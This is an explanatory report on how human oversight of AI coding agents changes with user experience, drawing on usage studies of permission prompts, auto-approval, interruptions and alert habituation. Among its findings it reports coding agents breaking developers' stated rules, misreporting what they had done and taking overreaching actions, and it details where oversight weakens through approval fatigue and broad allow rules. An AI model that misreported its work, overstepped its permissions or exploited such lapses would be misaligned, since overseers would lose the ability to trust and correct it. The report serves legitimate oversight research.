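# How human oversight of AI agents changes with experience

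## What overseeing an AI agent involves, and what counts as experience

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Human oversight of an agent is whatever people do to monitor it, check its work, step in or overrule it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage records from the coding agent Claude Code, found that experienced users let the agent run without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, and that they also interrupted it more often. Experienced users may have learned where their attention is most useful, or they may simply check less.

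Most of the direct evidence comes from software development, where agents first became popular, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

### One coding task, from request to merged code

Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks Claude Code to add a feature that lets customers download their old invoices. The whole job is one session, a continuous piece of work with the agent. A session consists of turns, each running from the developer's message to the moment the agent stops. Within a turn, the agent may make dozens of tool calls, each a single action such as opening a file or running the tests.

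Before the agent starts work, the developer can set standing rules that allow a type of action, refuse it or require her approval. For the invoice job, she might allow the test suite, refuse any command that deletes files, and require her approval before code leaves her machine. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program enforces such rules whatever the model attempts, whereas a written instruction ("stay out of the payments folder") only influences what the model tries to do. Developers differ a lot in how much effort they put into setting limits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them colleagues at Microsoft. One kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had hardly touched the default settings.

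Next, Claude Code can read the code and propose a plan of changes without editing the source, and the developer then sends the plan back, rewrites it or approves it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a developer who approves a plan also chooses whether to review the coming edits one at a time or let them run without routine questions. This choice largely determines how many questions she will face for the rest of the job. Correcting a misunderstanding also takes little effort at this stage. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work on their own projects and found that they revised plans several times before handing them on, because the plan also serves as the agent's instructions.

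Now the agent needs to install a library that produces PDF files. Under manual approval, it stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks the developer to allow or refuse that one action. A developer who tires of these prompts can auto-approve, a setting that lets actions run without a prompt. Or she can use an automated check, in which a second model reviews actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. Recent versions of Claude Code start with this setting by default. Under both settings, the developer no longer decides on each action. Only the automated check reviews actions in her place, and it skips routine edits inside the project folder.

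Ten minutes later she glances at the screen, sees the agent rewriting the login code, and stops it. An interruption is a person's decision to stop or redirect an agent while it is working. It depends on somebody looking, and often nobody is. Park and colleagues' participants distinguished monitoring the agent from merely waiting for it, when they planned another task or watched YouTube. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely followed an agent live. Yet when *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 69.2% reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents when necessary. The last two findings can both be true, because Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers, who spoke in mid-2025, tended to hand over small tasks that finished quickly, and the survey answer doesn't show how often people interrupt.

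The agent may also stop on its own to ask a question or get a decision, which is called a check-in. For example, it may ask whether invoices for refunded orders should appear. Check-ins mostly settle what the person wants. In Anthropic's sample of Claude Code sessions, the agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. Check-ins depend on the agent noticing that something is unclear, so they offer little protection against a mistake it makes with confidence.

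The last step is review. The developer reads the changed lines, runs the tests and tries the download button. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, which a colleague can approve. Under the automated check, Claude Code by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. How closely people review varies with the project as much as with the person. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees read and approved every line of serious production code, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

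These points of control can partly substitute for one another. If a bad line of code gets past the plan and the prompt, a reviewer can still catch it in the changed files. But if an action takes effect at once and cannot be undone, such as deleting a customer database, review comes too late. Only a rule, an automated check, a prompt or a very quick interruption can prevent the damage.

### Supervisory control and the five user roles

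Engineers studied this kind of work long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control describes people who direct and monitor an automatic system, such as an aircraft autopilot or an industrial robot, instead of operating it by hand. The supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the run, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Park and colleagues asked the developers in their study to draw their own version of this process. In the developers' version, the initial teaching had merged into planning, because an agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, and review had become a separate stage. The developers also kept some of what they learned in files of rules and project notes that the agent reads at the start of the next job, instead of relying on memory. This complicates any study of experience, because a developer who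 steps in less than she used to may be relying on judgements she made months ago and wrote down.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user and illustrates each role with the same request for a research report.

An operator plans and drives the work, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on demand. A collaborator shares the planning, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant comments on work that the agent leads, and can pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit the agent's output or take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

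The word "approver" can be misleading, because Feng and colleagues use it for someone who leaves nearly everything to the agent, whereas a person who answers a prompt before every command keeps the agent at a low level of autonomy. A person's role also changes during a job. On the invoice task, the developer collaborates on the plan, then moves close to the approver's role once the automated check takes over. She never becomes a mere observer, because she can still stop the agent and redirect it.

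Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. But a design determines only what the person overseeing the agent may do, and Feng and colleagues also ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its label indicates.

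### Four things called experience

Studies of oversight use the word "experience" for at least four different things.

Anthropic measures time with the tool by counting sessions. That time can teach a person where the agent fails. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees felt familiar with what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time, and said this helped in guiding the work. But people can also become careless with time, and 33.6% of the respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions said they had grown less careful about prompts.

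The number of prompts a person has already seen in a session measures experience over a much shorter period. Seeing many prompts can cause habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly without consequence. It can also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because there are so many and because many prove needless. People who have used the tool for less time may see more prompts. A newcomer using manual approval might answer a hundred in an afternoon, while a veteran who auto-approves answers none.

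A person needs knowledge of the subject to recognise a mistake at all, and that knowledge is narrower than people tend to assume. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experts over-rely on AI especially in matters just outside their expertise, for example when an experienced developer has an agent write in a programming language new to them.

Finally, experience can mean professional seniority, either years in the trade or rank in the firm, and the findings on seniority seem to conflict. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept agent-written code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which experienced developers kept control of agents through prompting, approving plans and validating results. Both findings may hold, since a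 person who has argued over the plan beforehand has better grounds for accepting the code.

The four do not always go together in one person. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, including a senior developer with six to ten years in IT but less than six months with AI assistants, and a junior with one to two years of using them. It is unclear which of the two is the more experienced overseer, and the follow-up survey cannot settle this because it had no question about seniority.

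The invoice task could also go to an engineer with twenty years of experience who has used Claude Code for three days, is working in a language she barely reads, and is on her eightieth approval prompt of the day. The tool's novelty should make her cautious, but answering so many prompts pushes her to approve actions without checking them. Her years in the job have taught her to plan and test, yet she may read a faulty line carefully and miss the error because she doesn't know the language well. A study that recorded only her years in the job would classify her as an expert.

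### Targeted or eroded oversight

Targeted oversight means making fewer checks and focusing on the actions most likely to do harm. Anthropic interprets its own records in roughly this way, arguing that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action. The company has a commercial interest in that interpretation, but the argument has some force. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls on its public API, the service through which other firms build on its models, appear irreversible, so a person who stops approving the rest one by one may give up little protection.

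Oversight erodes when people check an agent's actions less often or less carefully and become less likely to catch harmful ones. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI has this effect because it wears down capacities that oversight needs, including vigilance and practised skill. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed. On this view, the rarity of irreversible actions is a danger, because a person used to harmless requests is likely to miss a request for an irreversible action.

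Both accounts fit what an interviewee said in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Whether that is a lapse depends on trust calibration, which is how well a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both accounts. It describes approval fatigue as a weakness that defeats the purpose of approval prompts, and takes Anthropic's usage data as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

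The hypotheses do make different predictions:

| Measure | Targeted oversight | Eroded oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approvals | Fall, mainly for harmless or reversible actions | Fall for dangerous actions too |
| Interruptions | Hold steady or rise, and cluster around risky actions | Fall, or rise for reasons unrelated to danger |
| Catch rate | Holds or rises | Falls |
| Harm, for the same work and the same agent | Stays level or falls | Rises, perhaps after a long quiet spell |

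The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that an overseer stops. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions individually let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in prompts, a catch rate of about 60% for those actions. An overall catch rate would also count harmful actions that ran without a prompt as misses, unless something else stopped them.

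The table's last row includes a condition because harm depends on more than the overseer. If an agent makes *n* tool calls, a share *p* of them harmful, and the overseer catches a share *c* of those, the expected harm is *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *d*, where *d* is the average damage of a harmful action that gets through. A better model lowers *p*, so harm can fall from one year to the next even if the overseer gets worse. Harm can also rise under a good overseer who hands over more work, because that increases *n*.

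Both hypotheses predict fewer manual approvals, so counting approvals can't show which is right. In an invented example, two developers, Anna and Ben, each answer 100 prompts a day. Five of the prompts are for harmful actions, and each developer refuses three of those. A year later, each answers 20 prompts a day. Anna has auto-approved tests and file reads but kept the prompts for deletions, deployments and passwords. All five harmful actions still reach her, and because she has less to read, she refuses four. Ben has auto-approved whatever came up most often, including deletions, so only two harmful actions reach him, and he refuses one. If nothing else stops the rest, Anna's catch rate has risen from 60% to 80% and Ben's has fallen from 60% to 20%, although both answer the same number of prompts.

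The number of interruptions is a limited measure of oversight because people interrupt agents for different reasons. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Stopping a hanging agent raises the count even if the person hasn't caught anything dangerous.

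Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how attentive people feel), behavioural oversight (what they visibly do) and effective oversight. In their experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. Participants often missed the defect even though they ran generic checks and felt highly confident. A catch rate measures effective oversight more directly, but calculating one requires knowing which actions the overseer should have refused. Researchers can ensure they know this by using a planted test action, a harmless request that looks dangerous and that the overseer should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends such a test for people who approve agents' proposals in finance, with the system blocking the action before it takes effect.

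## More automatic approval and more interruption: what usage records show

The argument that experienced users still supervise their agents rests largely on two trends in Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code: as people complete more sessions, they use full auto-approve more often and also interrupt more often. Whether the extra interruptions make up for fewer manual approvals depends on what people interrupt and why.

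### The February 2026 study

Anthropic used records from Claude Code and its public API. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can link requests into whole sessions and see how long the agent worked and who stopped it. On the public API, it sees individual tool calls from thousands of customers but can't reliably join them into sessions. Because of privacy limits, the conversations were classified by Claude rather than by a researcher, and Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could.

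The two curves cover interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study came out on 18 February 2026, so no account in it was more than five months old. A person would have to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. The "experienced" end of each curve therefore describes very heavy users with only a few months of practice.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions, and this share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The interruption rate may level off among the most experienced users, but there were too few of them for Anthropic to be sure.

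Most turns are too short to give users much time to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over the months studied. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as the user base doubled.

Anthropic explains both curves by suggesting that newcomers approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that the higher interruption rate may reflect active monitoring by people with better instincts for when to intervene, and concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". The claim about instincts matters most for safety, but a rise in interruptions is not enough to support it.

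People most often interrupted Claude to make technical corrections or because a run was slow or excessive. They also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing the code (7%), or had changed their minds about the requirements (5%). These categories cover about two thirds of the sample. None is specifically for stopping a dangerous action, although such cases could be among the corrections, the excessive runs or the unlisted remainder. Anthropic also didn't break the reasons down by experience, so we can't tell whether experienced users stop the agent for better reasons than new users do.

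Claude's reasons for stopping differed from people's reasons for interrupting it. It stopped to offer a choice of approaches, seek approval, gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) and ask for missing credentials or access (12%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments.

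Independent records disagree about whether the agent or the user stops work more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from open-source developers who had opted in to a session-recording tool. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, and about 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code. In those Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Definitions may explain part of the disagreement. The paper's example of a check-in is a call to a dedicated question tool, so a question that Claude writes at the end of a message might not be counted. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on check-ins in place of a person who is watching.

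On the public API, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when the agent was moderating a message that a user had written. The 20-point gap is accurate only if this mistake is equally common on simple and complex tasks.

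Anthropic offers two explanations for the gap: approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It cannot test the second explanation because it doesn't know how long the people behind API traffic have been using agents. Taken at face value, the API result is the less reassuring half of the study, because people are least involved in the tasks where errors are hardest to foresee.

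### How far the change of setting explains the interruptions

A person who is asked to approve each action can redirect the agent when asked. Under auto-approve, they can redirect it before the turn ends only by interrupting. So people might interrupt more because they have changed the setting, even if their judgement hasn't improved.

Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% of turns under auto-approve, and that these rates are the same for newcomers and veterans. Newcomers run 20% of their turns under auto-approve and veterans 40%. Out of 1,000 turns each:

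| | Newcomers | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns under manual approval | 800 | 600 |
| Interruptions in those turns, at 1% | 8 | 6 |
| Turns under auto-approve | 200 | 400 |
| Interruptions in those turns, at 21% | 42 | 84 |
| Total interruptions | 50 (5%) | 90 (9%) |

The total rises from 5% to 9%, as in Anthropic's data, although nobody in the example watches more closely or judges better than before.

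The example is an extreme case. When the auto-approve share grows by 20 percentage points, the overall rate grows by 0.2 times the gap between the two interruption rates, so a rise of four points requires a gap of 20. The change of setting alone produces both totals only if people interrupt 1% of manual turns and 21% of auto-approve turns. If they interrupted auto-approve turns twice as often as manual ones, the rates would be about 4.2% and 8.3%, and the change of setting would lift the total from 5% to only 5.8%. Something else would have to explain the other three points. Anthropic has not published separate interruption rates for the two settings, which would show how much of the rise comes from the change of setting.

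The calculation also makes two simplifications. First, it treats shares of sessions as shares of turns, though an auto-approve session may well contain fewer and longer turns than a manual one. Second, it combines figures from experience bands that don't match. The 20% is for everyone with fewer than 50 sessions, but the 5% is for people with around 10. The 40% is for people with 750 sessions, and Anthropic gives no session count for the 9%.

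The nearest evidence on whether a 20-point gap is believable comes from Baumann and colleagues, who sorted sessions by who wrote the code that developers finally committed. In a quarter of sessions people wrote all of it, and in 41% the agent wrote more than 99%. Across this whole range, developers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. The rate also held steady from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% to over 50%. The sessions were sorted by authorship, not by approval setting, but if a hands-off style of work made people twenty times as likely to interrupt, these rates should show some sign of it, and they differ by less than two points. The change of setting probably explains only part of Anthropic's rise.

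Longer turns could explain some of the rest. A per-turn interruption rate counts a turn with two actions the same as one with fifty, although the longer turn gives a person far more to object to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, used a model to rate how well each user understood the task at hand. A novice's prompt set off about five actions on average and an expert's about twelve. The rating measures subject knowledge, not time with the tool, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if newcomers to the tool also average five actions per turn and veterans twelve, interrupting 5% of turns means one interruption per 100 actions for newcomers, and interrupting 9% means one per 133 for veterans. Experienced users could therefore be interrupting more of their turns but a smaller share of the agent's actions.

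### Whether refusing a prompt counts as an interruption

Anthropic's article describes interrupting as something people do to give feedback while Claude is working. It does not state whether refusing a permission prompt counts as an interruption.

In a log of stopped turns, some refusals in Claude Code may look exactly like interruptions. According to Anthropic's documentation, a bare "No" in the main conversation stops the turn, whereas a "No" with a comment lets Claude continue, using the comment as guidance.

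The interruption count probably includes rejected plans as well. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interruptions, the agent's last action was the tool call that presents a finished plan for approval, although that call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. They conclude that users often interrupt just as planning turns into execution. But the agent is already waiting for an answer at that point, so a simpler explanation is that the log records a rejected plan as an interruption.

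The comparison between newcomers and veterans depends on what counts as an interruption. Newcomers see more permission prompts, so they have more chances to refuse one. If refusals count, the true growth in stopping an agent mid-run is larger than four points. If rejected plans count and veterans plan more, some of the measured growth comes from people rejecting plans. Rejecting a plan is useful oversight, and arguably takes less work than catching the same mistake later, but it isn't evidence that anyone watches the agent while it runs.

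Whether refusals count as interruptions also affects the worked example. Users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and one turn can contain several prompts. If most refusals counted, the interruption rate under manual approval could hardly be as low as 1%, and the switch to automatic approval would explain less of the rise in interruptions.

### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's own staff

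One figure in the February study seems to conflict with the rise in interruptions. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

The two sets of figures almost certainly count different things. A typical session in Anthropic's expertise study has about four turns, so an interruption rate of 9% per turn would mean roughly one interruption in every three sessions. A session would need 60 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions at that rate. "Interventions" must therefore include much more than stopping the agent mid-run, perhaps most of the messages in which a person corrects or redirects it. So staff could be sending fewer corrections even as customers stop more turns.

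The fall also doesn't show that staff were checking less. They had four more months of practice, which may have improved their instructions, and the model and the product improved too. A more reliable agent needs fewer corrections even if people watch it just as closely. The doubled success rate is consistent with this explanation, but it covers only the most difficult category of task, and Claude judged the success. It also measures whether the work got done, not whether anything harmful went unnoticed along the way.

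Evidence from outside the company also suggests that people have had less reason to object to what agents do. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from several coding agents, including part of the SWE-chat collection, to find breakdowns that were visible because the developer pushed back. The overall rate of these breakdowns declined over time, but breaking a rule the developer had stated and misreporting what the agent had done each grew as a share of the total. Misreporting would be especially hard to notice for a developer who relies on the agent's own account of its work. Because the study could count only failures that somebody objected to, the measured rate would also decline if developers had stopped noticing failures.

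A person reaches session 750 months after session 10, usually with a better model. Better models should have reduced interruptions, but interruptions rose. This is some evidence that Anthropic's two curves reflect a real change in people's behaviour.

### Defaults, harder tasks and people who leave

When Anthropic ran its study, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Everyone who hadn't changed the settings was under manual approval, so the auto-approve rate had little room to fall. Some of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day. Saved choices add to the increase. In current versions, a developer who answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command creates a standing rule that, according to Claude Code's documentation, applies to all future sessions in that repository. One such answer in the first week can remove prompts for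 months, even if the developer's trust doesn't grow.

A later change of default shows how strongly such settings affect the counts. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the starting mode for new sessions on most individual and team plans. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. These interruptions seem to include pauses for permission prompts, so the figure cannot be compared with the 5% and 9%. New users now start with roughly as much automatic approval as experienced users had reached last winter, so a repeat of the study with people who joined after August would measure a different transition.

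Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work, which naturally needs more human input, as Anthropic suggests in a footnote. In its data, people interrupt more as tasks become more complex. The work done on Claude Code was also changing in this period. According to Anthropic's expertise study, the estimated freelance price of the average session's work rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. These are monthly averages across all users, so they don't show whether a given person takes on harder work at session 750 than at session 10, and price is a rough guide to difficulty.

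Users leaving may also affect the curves, which compare everyone who reached session 10 with the much smaller group who reached session 750. These groups could differ from the start. Suppose half of all newcomers interrupt 1% of their turns and the other half 9%, for an average of 5%. If the first half quit, the average rises to 9% even though nobody's behavior has changed. Some evidence suggests that struggling novices give up more readily. In the expertise study, 19% of troubled sessions by people rated as novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Abandoning a session is not the same as leaving the product, but it may well lead to that. Anthropic could check by plotting the early sessions of only those users who later reached session 750.

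The same expertise study gives the best evidence that knowledgeable people intervene effectively. Among sessions that hit trouble, 4% of those with novice users still ended in verified success (hard evidence such as passing tests), compared with 15% for experts, after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month and other differences. This looks like skill at steering, but the model that rated expertise considered, among other signals, whether the user tended to correct Claude, so the rating partly includes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Expertise here also means knowledge of the subject rather than practice with Claude. The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, which is too few to trace how anyone changes with practice.

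### What users had switched off by June 2026

People's settings files show which actions they have stopped checking, which can't be learned from interruption counts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that allowed shell commands, the text commands an agent uses to run programs, move files or contact servers. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either bypassed permission prompts altogether at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

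A standing rule that allows only the test suite removes little protection, but many of these rules were far broader. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, for example any command that starts Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. It doesn't make clear whether the percentages are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect switched the prompts off; otherwise, about half had.

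Either way, this is poor evidence for targeted oversight. Users who wrote rules giving Python blanket permission are more like Ben than Anna, the two invented developers in the previous section. Ben auto-approved whatever came up most often, while Anna kept the prompts for deletions and deployments. These users' settings allow any Python script to run, whether it formats a table or empties it.

Some of this automatic approval may be justified. Anthropic's documentation advises bypassing prompts only in isolated environments, such as containers, where Claude Code can't cause damage, and some of the 25% of sessions may have run in one. A developer with a broad rule may also review every changed line before merging. The settings data don't include information about isolation or later review, and Anthropic did not split them by experience.

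But they make the February study harder to interpret. A session without full auto-approve may still have raised hardly any prompts for a person to approve, if a broad rule already covered most shell commands. The real difference between newcomers and veterans could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between 20% and 40%.

Anthropic's interpretation also changed. In February it presented experienced users' hands-off style as a shift towards monitoring. In August, when introducing the automated check as the new default, it cited the settings files and an experiment in which paid testers missed most dangerous commands as further evidence that manual review had become habitual. The two positions are compatible, since people may click through prompts and still watch the agent's progress. But each suited what Anthropic was arguing for at the time, and the figures on broad rules are harder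 to explain away than the interruption rate.

Some individuals do appear to target their oversight, adjusting it to the stakes. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who leaves routine work to the automated check but verifies each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but returns to one-by-one review when Claude is commenting on colleagues' code. Anthropic chose to feature both men as customers, so their examples show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

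### Records from other tools and vendors

No other vendor's published figures reproduce Anthropic's pair of curves. What exists measures neighbouring things, often under the same names.

*AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells engineering analytics, used Claude Code telemetry from client firms and defined supervision as the share of a turn's time in which a human is active. Supervision was low (30% or less) in 9% of ordinary turns (the shortest 90%) and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of this difference follows from turn length, since a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a ninety-minute one. Jellyfish also can't distinguish a person who interrupts the agent from one who adds context, so its data can't confirm or refute the rise in interruptions that Anthropic found.

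Data from the code editor Cursor suggest that experienced users divide their attention among several agents. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. On 29 June 2026, 81% of its power users employed subagents, helper agents that take on part of a job, compared with 15% of the middle group. Cursor ranks people by the amount of text their agents process, and running several agents increases that amount, so the comparison offers little evidence of how practice changes any one person's behavior. But someone running four agents can watch at most one of them closely. Such users might interrupt as often per turn as before, because they still stop the problems they happen to see, even though they see a smaller share of the agents' actions.

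Cursor's other published figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's because it measures how often the tool interrupts people, rather than how often people stop the agent. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption, which happens when Cursor's automated check blocks an action and the user is asked a question. The check, now the default for new users, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews.

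Little public data exists on how people use Codex and GitHub Copilot. Tang and colleagues had 517 Codex sessions and 366 Copilot sessions, too few to trace how users change. Their collection and SWE-chat do show that most correction happens after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that developers corrected the agent's output, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Even if experience nearly doubles the interruption rate, interruptions remain a small share of how people correct agents, and neither dataset shows how corrections made after the agent finishes change with experience.

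The closest evidence comes from Suproteem Sarkar's 2025 study of Cursor users, which measured experience as years of work rather than time with the tool. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary of Cursor's own post, reports that each standard deviation of additional experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting agent-written code. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article on the same study, gives a likely reason. More experienced developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send planning messages before any code was written, and people who planned first accepted more of the result. But RDEL also reports that designers accepted generated code 14% more often than engineers. Designers are presumably less able than engineers to spot faults in code, so a high acceptance rate can come from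 careful preparation or from not knowing what to look for.

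## How repeated permission prompts lose attention

Developers who still answer permission prompts approve nearly all of them. Anthropic put the approval rate in Claude Code at 97% in August 2026, and Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a person who studied every one would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The safety risk is that someone who has just approved a hundred harmless commands will overlook a dangerous one. Habituation, fatigue from workload, and a tendency to miss things that rarely appear all make that more likely.

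### Three ways to miss a dangerous command

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a comparison that the brain makes automatically. When a developer first reads a permission prompt, she forms a mental model of it. Her brain checks the next prompt against that model, and if the two look alike, she relies on the model and pays less attention to the prompt itself, perhaps without noticing. Habituation also starts quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports a large drop in visual processing after only the second showing of a warning.

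Because the mental model fades with time, rest should restore some attention. A prompt that looks different should too, since it doesn't fit the model. But the prompt for a dangerous command doesn't look different if it has the same box and buttons. Habituation can even affect warnings a person has never seen. Experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* showed that it carries over from ordinary notifications to security warnings that resemble them.

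Workload fatigue comes from the effort each prompt takes. A prompt usually arrives while the developer is thinking about something else. She has to leave that problem, work out what the command would do, decide, and find her place again. She may do this properly for five prompts an hour, but with forty she will start to save effort, perhaps by reading only the first word of each command. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) call this cognitive overload, meaning that people get more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. Rest or a lighter load should help, but redesigning the prompt should make little difference, because the effort goes into judging the command. Removing needless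 prompts should help most, since they take effort and also teach people that prompts rarely matter.

The rare-target effect comes from research on visual search, in which people look for something such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Among professionals, miss rates have reached 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

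Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the misses as a change in willingness to report a target, where people who rarely find one want stronger evidence before they say yes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who have answered "no" many times press "no" out of habit before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

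Like the images in these searches, a permission prompt stays in view until the person responds. Classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that vanished whether or not anyone noticed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays in front of the radiologist until she moves on, and she can still miss the cancer. Similarly, a developer who misses a dangerous command in a prompt had the chance to read it.

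The three processes make different predictions:

| Process | After a night's rest | If the prompt looks different | If more of the prompts are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention partly recovers | Attention recovers | Little change |
| Fatigue from workload | Attention recovers | Little change | Attention improves, if there are fewer needless prompts |
| Rare-target effect | Little change | Little change | People miss a smaller share of the dangerous ones |

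In practice they overlap. For example, if Dewis and colleagues are right that people miss rare targets because their minds wander, a break may also help people notice them.

### Security warnings over five days and three weeks

Most earlier studies of habituation to warnings took place in a single session, so they couldn't show whether attention recovers. Vance and colleagues followed the same people for longer. In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others changed between showings, for instance by turning red, growing or jiggling.

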